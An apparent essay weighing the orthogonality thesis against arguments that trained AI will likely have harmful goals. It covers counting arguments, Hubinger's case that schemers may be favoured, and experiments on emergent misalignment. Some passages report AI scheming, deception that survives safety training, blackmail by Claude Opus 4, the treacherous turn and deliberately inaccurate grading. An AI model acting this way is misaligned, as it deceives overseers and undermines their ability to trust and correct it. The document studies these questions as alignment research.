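*What is the orthogonality thesis?* reports Millidge as claiming that Yudkowsky's version is false for modern deep learning, but his argument doesn't show that. Yudkowsky compares an agent that wants paperclips with one that makes them for pay, and neither has to be able to switch to something else. Specialisation could even favour the agent that wants paperclips, since it can forget everything irrelevant to them, while the agent that accepts the alien's offer of pay has to be flexible enough to take on a new job.

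Millidge's argument does weaken one defense of the thesis. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that for every mind able to calculate how to make cubes for payment, there is another in which the same calculations directly control its actions. This is easy to picture if the calculations happen in a separate part of the mind, but the fast systems Millidge describes may have no such part. The second mind could still exist, but we couldn't infer this just by imagining the first one rewired.

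He concludes instead that we may get one or several fully general AIs if highly capable systems are easy to make flexible, and a very large number of specialised systems if they are hard to make flexible. One of his readers took the argument to mean that a chatbot is easy to align with friendly conversation and hard to align with seeking power, while the reverse is true of an AI that learns to win long games. Another thought that models trained on broad human data can pursue any goal that people might plausibly have. Both readers' claims are predictions about particular kinds of training, and they could be wrong even if the possible designs included an equally simple agent for every goal.

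### Taylor's objection

Taylor's criticism is more fundamental than Millidge's because she doubts that agents have a distinct set of values at all. She rejects the view that all intelligent agents end up with the same goals, and thinks entities like the paperclip maximizer are possible. But she also rejects the tractability version. She argues that values shift as intelligence grows, but don't all converge. She calls this relationship oblique to distinguish it from both orthogonality and the diagonal line that would represent full convergence.

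She broadly accepts the thought experiment about paperclips, but argues that it works by putting a strange belief in place of a strange desire. Readers find it hard to imagine wanting paperclips for their own sake, so Yudkowsky asks them to imagine believing that paperclips will bring a reward. This swap is legitimate because beliefs and values can stand in for each other. Suppose one person thinks the chance of rain is one in three, and counts getting wet as a loss of 6. Another thinks the chance is one in two, but counts getting wet as a loss of only 3. Both lose an amount c if they carry an umbrella on a dry day, and nothing if they carry it in the rain. They should take the umbrella under these conditions:

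- First person: (2/3) × c < (1/3) × 6
- Second person: (1/2) × c < (1/2) × 3

Both reduce to c < 3, so the two people always make the same choice, and nobody could tell from their behaviour which one thinks rain more likely and which one dislikes it more. Taylor reasons that beliefs plainly change with intelligence. A smarter worker, for instance, would revise its opinions about which aliens will pay. Since a difference in values can be swapped for a difference in beliefs without changing behaviour, Taylor thinks it would be odd if values did not change too.

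The swap alone doesn't prove this. If both people get the same new evidence about the weather and update correctly, they will keep making the same choices without either having to change how much they mind getting wet. Taylor treats the argument as fairly weak and puts more weight on the fact that real reasoners can't work out everything that follows from what they know.

Taylor's model for such reasoners is logical induction, a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. Programs bet on which statements are true, and the market sets the probabilities. Some statements can't be proved or disproved, and their probabilities could end up almost anywhere. Further reasoning still changes these probabilities, because they have to fit with everything else in the market. She sees no way to divide such a system into beliefs that converge and values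 that stay fixed.

Taylor's most concrete argument is that an agent's goals depend on its picture of what the world contains, and that this picture changes as the agent becomes more intelligent. Geraschenko had raised the issue in 2016, asking whether there could be a powerful agent that wanted to maximize phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off. He also asked whether a paperclip maximizer would loosen its definition of a paperclip once it learned that static electricity can hold paper together. Yudkowsky thought both questions had the same answer. Taylor expects paperclips to seem like a natural category to a mind of about human intelligence, but an increasingly artificial one to a mind far beyond it.

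Wanting paperclips differs from being paid to make them. A worker who isn't sure whether an object is a paperclip can find out whether the alien will pay for it, but an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake must decide for itself while its understanding of physics is changing. This looks like the special difficulty in keeping a goal that Yudkowsky agreed would count against his claim.

Yudkowsky's defenders could answer that "make paperclips" was never a complete goal, and that adding a rule for every hard case makes the goal longer without making the agent more complicated than its goal. But someone could give this answer whenever a difficulty came up, which would make the tractability version true by definition, and Yudkowsky said he didn't want that. To keep it empirical, he would have to show that an agent can carry its goal through a large change in its picture of the world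 without extra difficulty. Taylor knows of no satisfactory solution to that problem and says she would drop this argument if someone found one.

Even if she is right, the possibility claim mostly holds, as one of her readers pointed out. Many different goals could still survive growing intelligence if they fitted the world well enough. Her view also doesn't imply that the surviving goals would be good for people. She guesses that the angle between intelligence and values is only about 3 degrees, where zero would put them on the same line, but admits she isn't sure what the number measures. The same reader suspected the angle was 60 degrees.

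### More than one claim under one name

Yudkowsky's tractability version weakens one form of the charge. Geraschenko and Belrose both complained that the defensible form of the thesis has too little content. Yudkowsky's version isn't trivial, he says what would refute it, and it has attracted serious objections, so he isn't retreating to a truism when he defends it.

A middle position would help with the motte-and-bailey charge only if defending it also supported the bolder claims. Yudkowsky's stronger version supports them only with an added assumption about how AIs acquire their goals. Someone who claims that harmful goals are almost certain, but defends the stronger version when challenged, has still changed the subject.

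The shared name also makes it easier to do this without noticing. "Strong form" sounds like a bolder claim about what AI will be like. *What is the orthogonality thesis?* describes it as the claim that "creating AI systems with arbitrary goals" involves no special difficulty, and warns only in a footnote against reading this as a forecast. Yudkowsky's 2023 remark that one can "just as easily" have a superintelligence that makes paperclips can be misread the same way. A commenter on *contra nora belrose on orthogonality thesis being trivial* couldn't at first tell what the strong form added to the ordinary thesis, then decided that it showed something could fill a galaxy with paperclips, which is again the claim about possibility. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* makes the opposite mistake and treats the strong form as a forecast about training and competition.

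Millidge's readers had similar trouble. One was confused until finding the distinction between design and runtime, which was then in a footnote. Millidge moved it into the main text and said he needed a better name for his subject, perhaps "well factoredness". When someone shared the post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter objected that the thesis is only that an AI with any given goal is possible, but added that people who argue that doom is likely really mean the stronger claim that a typical AI built by humans won't have recognisably human values. Another commenter replied that they usually saw the thesis used this way, in stories about a simple AI that starts with a silly goal and keeps it until it becomes superintelligent.

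On balance, I would count the extra version against the label and in favour of Yudkowsky.

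## Is the likelihood claim defended on grounds of its own?

Writers who expect advanced AI to have harmful goals usually give reasons that don't come from the orthogonality thesis. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), for example, Yudkowsky and Soares base their prediction on how developers train AI. The motte-and-bailey charge fails against anyone who gives such separate reasons, even if the reasons are bad. The main exception is the simplest form of the counting argument, which treats a vast range of possible goals as equally likely. Someone who argues that way relies almost entirely on the possibility claim.

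### Counting possible goals

A LessWrong post from May 2026, *counting arguments in ai safety*, criticises a version that runs roughly as follows:

1. A superintelligent AI's goals will fall somewhere in a vast space of possible goals.
2. The goals that are compatible with our survival occupy only a tiny corner of that space.
3. We have no good reason to think that training strongly favours that corner.
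4. So the AI will probably have goals that lead to our deaths.

The possibility claim supports step 1. If a highly intelligent agent can have almost any goal, the space of possible goals doesn't shrink as AI becomes more capable. But the claim doesn't establish how likely each goal is. To infer that a tiny corner of the space has a tiny probability, we have to spread probability evenly over the space. The usual justification is the principle of indifference, on which we should treat outcomes as equally probable if we have no evidence that favours any of them.

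Tarsney makes this assumption precise with a formal definition of a "random agent". The agent's utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, is drawn at random in a way that is symmetric between outcomes. If there are n outcomes and the agent has one favourite, each outcome has a 1/n chance of being that favourite, so a world full of thriving people is no likelier to be it than a world full of paperclips. Developers train AI to break this symmetry, so a trained AI would be a random agent only if training did not break it at all.

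A small example shows how much depends on the even spread. Suppose there are 1,000 possible goals, of which only 10 are safe for people, and let w be how many times likelier training makes each safe goal than each harmful one. Then:

P(harmful goal) = 990 / (990 + 10w)

| How we assign probability | Chance of a harmful goal |
|---|---|
| Evenly over all 1,000 goals (w = 1) | 99% |
| Evenly over three groups: helping people (all 10 safe goals), making objects, and scoring well on some measure | 67% |
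| Each safe goal is 99 times as likely as each harmful one | 50% |
| Each safe goal is 500 times as likely as each harmful one | about 17% |

The possible goals are the same in every row. Sorting them into three groups may seem arbitrary, but counting "make paperclips" and "make staples" as two goals and "help people" as one is also arbitrary.

The same difficulty arises in geometry, where it is called Bertrand's paradox. How likely is a random chord, a straight line between two points on a circle, to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle? If we pick the two endpoints at random, the answer is 1/3. If we pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, the answer is 1/2. If we pick a random point inside the circle and make it the chord's midpoint, the answer is 1/4. Each method spreads probability evenly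 over a different set of points, and the question doesn't specify which method to use. *Against Self-Location* (2024) cites the paradox as a reason to doubt that indifference is a basic principle of rationality.

A commenter on the LessWrong post objected that friendly goals would be rare however we divided up the space. The post's author called this a counting argument about counting arguments, and replied that hardly any of the DNA sequences that could produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs. Yet plenty of intelligent animals have legs, because natural selection favoured legs. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares such reasoning to a creationist argument that very few possible proteins work, so evolution could not have found a working one.

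The LessWrong post's author still thought that counting arguments provide some evidence. The commenter thought that counting does very little to settle the final answer, and gave made-up numbers to illustrate. A random neural network that happened to be superintelligent might have a 1 in 10<sup>9999</sup> chance of being friendly. Starting from a model trained on human data might raise the chance to about 20%, and further training might raise it to about 50%. On these figures, someone who knew how many possible minds are friendly but nothing about training would be wrong by thousands of orders of magnitude.

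### Belrose and Pope's parody

In his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considered whether training might produce a schemer, an AI that behaves well during training so that it can pursue its own goals later. An AI that isn't a schemer needs fairly specific goals to do well in training. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because good behaviour would be a means to all of them. So there are "more" possible schemers, and other things equal, we should expect training to produce one.

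Belrose answered this argument together with Quintin Pope, another AI researcher. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, constructed a parody with the same structure:

- To do well on new data, a neural network has to learn a fairly specific rule.
- A network that only memorises its training data can do anything at all on new data.
- There are therefore "more" networks that memorise, and we should expect training to produce one.

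The conclusion is false, and Belrose and Pope use an experiment on addition to show how badly the argument fails. There are 100 million ways to pair two numbers below 10,000, and 19,999 possible sums, so there are about 10<sup>430,100,828</sup> ways to assign a sum to every pair. The experimenters trained a network on only 992 problems. About 10<sup>430,096,561</sup> of the assignments get all 992 right, and the share of these that also get most other problems right was too small for Belrose and Pope's software to calculate. Trained networks learn to add anyway, so training clearly doesn't pick evenly from all the rules that fit the data.

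Neural networks can represent the bad rules. Tom Goldstein and colleagues found networks that do by deliberately rewarding failure on new data. These networks were nearly perfect on the training data but scored below 53% on new data, where guessing would score 50%. They were close neighbours of the network that ordinary training found, which scored 98.5%. This illustrates the difference between the possibility claim and the likelihood claim, because bad networks exist in enormous numbers and ordinary training still didn't find them.

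Carlsmith had explained the strict version of the counting argument without endorsing it. He preferred a "hazy" version, which holds that there are many ways for a model to become a schemer, so we should give the possibility substantial weight unless we have some further reason to rule it out. He also asked Belrose and Pope how they would reason about a murder in a town of 1,000 people. If we know only that one resident is the murderer, it seems sensible to give a resident called Mortimer P. Snodgrass a roughly one in a thousand probability of being guilty.

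This is a fair defence of indifference for people who know nothing else. But a detective who has fingerprints and a motive would stop dividing suspicion evenly among the residents. Similarly, people who want to predict an AI's goals know a good deal about how its developers trained it. They may not know enough to be confident, but they have reason not to treat all possible goals as equally likely.

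Belrose and Pope go too far in the other direction when they conclude that the chance of an AI spontaneously becoming a schemer is perhaps 0.1% or less. If a counting argument provides no evidence, rejecting it should return us to whatever we would have believed without it, which need not be close to zero. They do offer some separate evidence, but only briefly. For instance, neural networks tend to learn rules whose outputs change little when the inputs change slightly, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically when it notices a subtle sign that nobody is watching.

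The parody is also limited because memorisation is easier to detect than scheming. A network that memorises sums gives wrong answers to new problems, so developers can catch it with a simple test. As one commenter pointed out, a capable schemer would give the right answers throughout training, whatever its ultimate goals. Neural networks' success at addition is therefore only indirect evidence about which goals lie behind good behaviour.

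### Hubinger's reply

In the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, argued that Belrose and Pope had counted rules when they should have counted the programs that carry out each rule. He asked readers to find the mistake in the argument that a system fitted to points that lie on a line will probably memorise them, because there is only one way to implement a line but there are many ways to memorise the points and do something arbitrary elsewhere.

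He said the mistake is to assume that there is only one way to implement a line. We can write a short program that draws the line and then pad it with any junk we like. Suppose that every bit of a program is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The share of programs that begin with a particular string of k bits is then 2<sup>−k</sup>. If a line takes 20 bits and memorising the points takes 40, programs for the line are 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, times as common. This way of counting favours networks that learn the pattern, which is what we observe.

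Hubinger then applied the same method to schemers. Assume that a schemer and an aligned AI need equally long programs for understanding the world and searching for plans, so that they differ only in their goals. Let a be the number of bits needed to specify an aligned goal. A schemer needs some number of bits, l, to make its goal a long-term one, after which the remaining bits can be anything. Then:

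schemers / aligned AIs = 2<sup>−l</sup> / 2<sup>−a</sup> = 2<sup>a − l</sup>

If a is 30 and l is 20, schemers are 1,024 times as common. This can be true even if every schemer's goal takes more bits to write out in full than the aligned goal does.

Belrose and Pope's parody doesn't refute this version, which predicts that networks will learn to add. But the result depends entirely on whether a is larger than l. If we swap the two numbers in the example, aligned AIs become 1,024 times as common. The orthogonality thesis doesn't determine which number is larger, because it concerns which goals an agent could have, not how many bits a neural network would use for them. Hubinger thought l was probably smaller, but someone could reasonably think the opposite about a model that has already learned from human writing what "helpful" means.

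Belrose raised the more basic objection that this reasoning comes from a theoretical model of learning that no computer could run, and she saw no reason why it should apply to neural networks. She also denied that it was a form of indifference, because it assumes that shorter programs are more likely. Hubinger answered that the bias towards short programs follows from treating each bit evenly. He agreed that the model was only a first approximation, and said he had no "airtight mathematical argument" that deception is likely in neural networks. Another critic complained that he had merely restated informal intuitions in mathematical symbols.

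Hubinger also cited experiments in which he and his colleagues had trained models to behave deceptively, then tried to remove the behaviour with safety training. It disappeared from small models but survived in large ones. The critic objected that the researchers had put the deception into the models, so the results were weak evidence about whether it would arise on its own. Hubinger accepted that they hadn't seen it arise naturally, but still considered the experiments the best evidence available on whether training would remove deception.

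By this stage, the two sides were arguing about what training favours. Hubinger states the further assumptions he needs, and others can check them, so he can't be accused of passing off the possibility claim as a forecast. The accusation does fit someone who infers a probability of disaster directly from the size of the space of goals.

### The case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares start their argument from how AIs are trained. In the online supplement to their book, they imagine an AI that developers have trained to paint a barn red. It might end up caring about red barns, or it might instead like moving its arm in smooth patterns, seeing bright colours or getting approving looks. They think it would most likely have a collection of such preferences. These all lead to a red barn in training, but they could lead to very different behaviour once the AI was much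 smarter or had more control over its surroundings.

Yudkowsky and Soares's main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection "trained" our ancestors to reproduce, but people don't queue to donate to sperm and egg banks. In an online poll, Yudkowsky and Soares asked whether people would pay $1 for a million of next year's children to carry one of their chromosomes each, with the parents' consent. About 49% of more than 1,500 respondents refused, although this is the genetic equivalent of having thousands of children. Yudkowsky and Soares caution against taking the poll too seriously, partly because the offer came from "a shady superbeing".

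*Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* applies the same idea to current AI. An AI that deeply wants to help people and one with stranger drives that usually coincide with helpfulness will behave alike in ordinary conditions, so the piece looks at unusual ones. One example is Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model that resorted to blackmail and scheming.

Carlsmith reviewed this argument in November 2025, shortly before taking a job at Anthropic, though he was speaking only for himself. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, reconstructs it roughly as follows:

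1. If developers use anything like current techniques, they will get AIs with a tangle of strange drives that happened to produce highly rewarded behaviour in training.
2. What such an AI most wants is a world with basically no value for people.
3. A superintelligent AI of this kind could take over the world and get what it wants.
4. So, if developers build superintelligence with such techniques, the result will be a world with basically no value for people.

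Yudkowsky and Soares use the orthogonality thesis only to answer an objection. A reader might accept premise 1 but expect a superintelligence to notice that its drives were pointless and replace them with better ones. They argue from the thesis that a superintelligence needn't do this. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they treat whether AIs will have strange drives to begin with as a separate question. Their argument for the likelihood claim is therefore independent of the thesis, as was Yudkowsky's in 2016, when he gave reasons why ordinary engineering methods might fail.

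However, Yudkowsky and Soares's short explanation of why training gives AIs unintended preferences does rely on counting. They say that "there are many ways to perform well in training". A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay took this to be the kind of argument Belrose and Pope were criticising. The intended motive isn't unlikely just because many motives would lead an AI to paint a barn, in the same way that a network isn't unlikely to learn to add just because many wrong rules fit 992 sums. The comparison with evolution is supposed to provide the missing evidence about which motives training tends to produce.

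The commenter illustrated the problem with an experiment in which Langosco and colleagues trained an AI to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the AI learned to go right instead of looking for the coin. That result supports Yudkowsky and Soares, but when the researchers moved the coin in just a couple of percent of training episodes, the AI learned to look for it. Astronomically many odd rules would still have fitted the training data, but the AI learned the intended one. Another participant still thought that unwanted ways of generalizing vastly outweighed wanted ones, even after allowing for what neural networks tend to learn. The commenter asked why this argument wouldn't also rule out image classifiers, or chatbots that follow instructions in languages absent from their instruction training.

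*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) objects that the book's thesis rests on an analogy with evolution instead of evidence. Carlsmith identifies an important difference between evolution and AI training. Evolution could not have given our ancestors a desire for genetic fitness as such, because they had no concept of it. A language model learns concepts such as honesty and helpfulness from human writing, before developers do most of the shaping of its behaviour. Carlsmith acknowledges that a model can understand a concept without being motivated by it, but he thinks that learning the concept this early makes it more likely to become part of the model's motives.

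He still finds it plausible that current techniques produce strange motives. His main disagreement is about whether this would be fatal. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with many drives will probably have at least one that it can never fully satisfy, so it will always want more resources. If each of k drives independently had a probability p of being like this, the chance of at least one would be:

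P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

If an AI has 50 drives and each has a 5% chance of being ambitious, the chance that at least one is ambitious is about 92%. Carlsmith questions whether an AI would have so many different drives. He also points out that one ambitious drive would not be enough, because the AI's other motives, such as an aversion to breaking rules or a fear of failure, could outweigh it. Yudkowsky and Soares need to assume that taking over the world would be so easy for the AI that even a slight interest in doing so would outweigh those motives.

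Carlsmith argues that developers only need an AI that follows instructions and refuses opportunities to seize power, not one whose values they would trust to govern the universe. Its reasons for refusing might be quite unlike a person's. He compares this with image classifiers, which make some mistakes no person would make but can still be reliable enough to use. Even so, he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on strange motives to restrain AIs smarter than people. His answer makes the book's conclusion much less certain but does little to make the likelihood claim implausible.

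Thorstad is more sceptical. He accepts that training can produce unintended goals, as when an AI trained to open chests learned to hoard keys. But he argues that no known example comes close to the degree of misalignment needed for a catastrophe, and that many involve very simple systems. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model already far from the best available, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up its research, a scenario from Stuart Russell. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence against the old worry that an AI would interpret instructions disastrously literally. It is weaker evidence about motives, since a model that talks well about ethics may act differently. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that ChatGPT would encourage a psychotic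 person's delusions even after saying that nobody should.

### Evidence from trained models

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) tested how far the effects of a small amount of training could spread. They trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws and doesn't tell the user. The examples had nothing to do with ethics or politics. On a selected set of unrelated questions, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including praise for Nazis, while the original model gave almost none. The effect largely disappeared when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class.

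This result counts against treating a model's values as separate random draws. Training on one kind of bad behaviour changed many others at once, and the model acted like a recognisable human villain rather than an agent with some inscrutable goal. The result is also worrying, because developers could broadly change a model's values without meaning to. In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call it a minor piece of good news, since training a model to be good in one respect might make it good in others. They doubt that this would help with a superintelligence, because a model's concept of goodness might differ from real goodness in ways that matter under extreme pressure. They also say nobody knows how to make an AI robustly pursue one particular concept.

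In May 2026, Anthropic tested a more deliberate way of spreading good behaviour. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, then tested how the models themselves behaved in fictional dilemmas. Misbehaviour on that test fell to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing temptation. Training models directly on cases like those in the test also improved their scores on it, but not on separate audits. A good score can therefore mean that a model has learned something general or only that it has learned how to pass the test, and developers may need other evidence to tell which.

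In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May result, which concerned particular training methods and a particular test. Together they suggest that developers can influence a model's values a good deal, but not yet reliably. This counts equally against the view that ordinary training is bound to work and the practice of modelling an AI's goals as a random draw.

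Another Anthropic experiment found a preference that interfered with a task. *Book Review*, a critique of Yudkowsky and Soares's book in the newsletter Changing Lanes, describes how researchers asked models to grade transcripts and told them that a negative grade would lead to punishment for the transcript's author. The models gave positive grades about 74% of the time. When the researchers instead told the models, which had no memory of the earlier exercise, that a positive grade would lead to punishment, the figure fell to 3%. The reviewer thinks the book never shows that a capable AI must come to want things, but presents this result as a sign that AIs might be starting to. If so, the models failed at the task because they put sparing others ahead of grading accurately, which looks more like misplaced kindness than an alien drive.

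All these experiments involved models that people could still test and retrain. A far more capable AI would have options that no current model has, and might behave well in tests just so that people release it, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. Good results on today's models are still some evidence that training will keep working, provided they are less likely if it will eventually fail. Suppose someone starts with a 50% chance that current methods will fail on superintelligence. If good results are 90% likely when the methods will keep working and 60% likely when they will eventually fail, seeing them should lower the estimate to 40%. Someone who thinks weak models would look equally good either way shouldn't change the estimate.

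Yudkowsky and Soares are close to that last position. Carlsmith replies that people often treat a model's bad behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard but don't treat good behaviour as evidence that it is easy. He thinks someone could consistently treat neither as evidence, but that anyone who counts the blackmail as evidence should count the good behaviour too.
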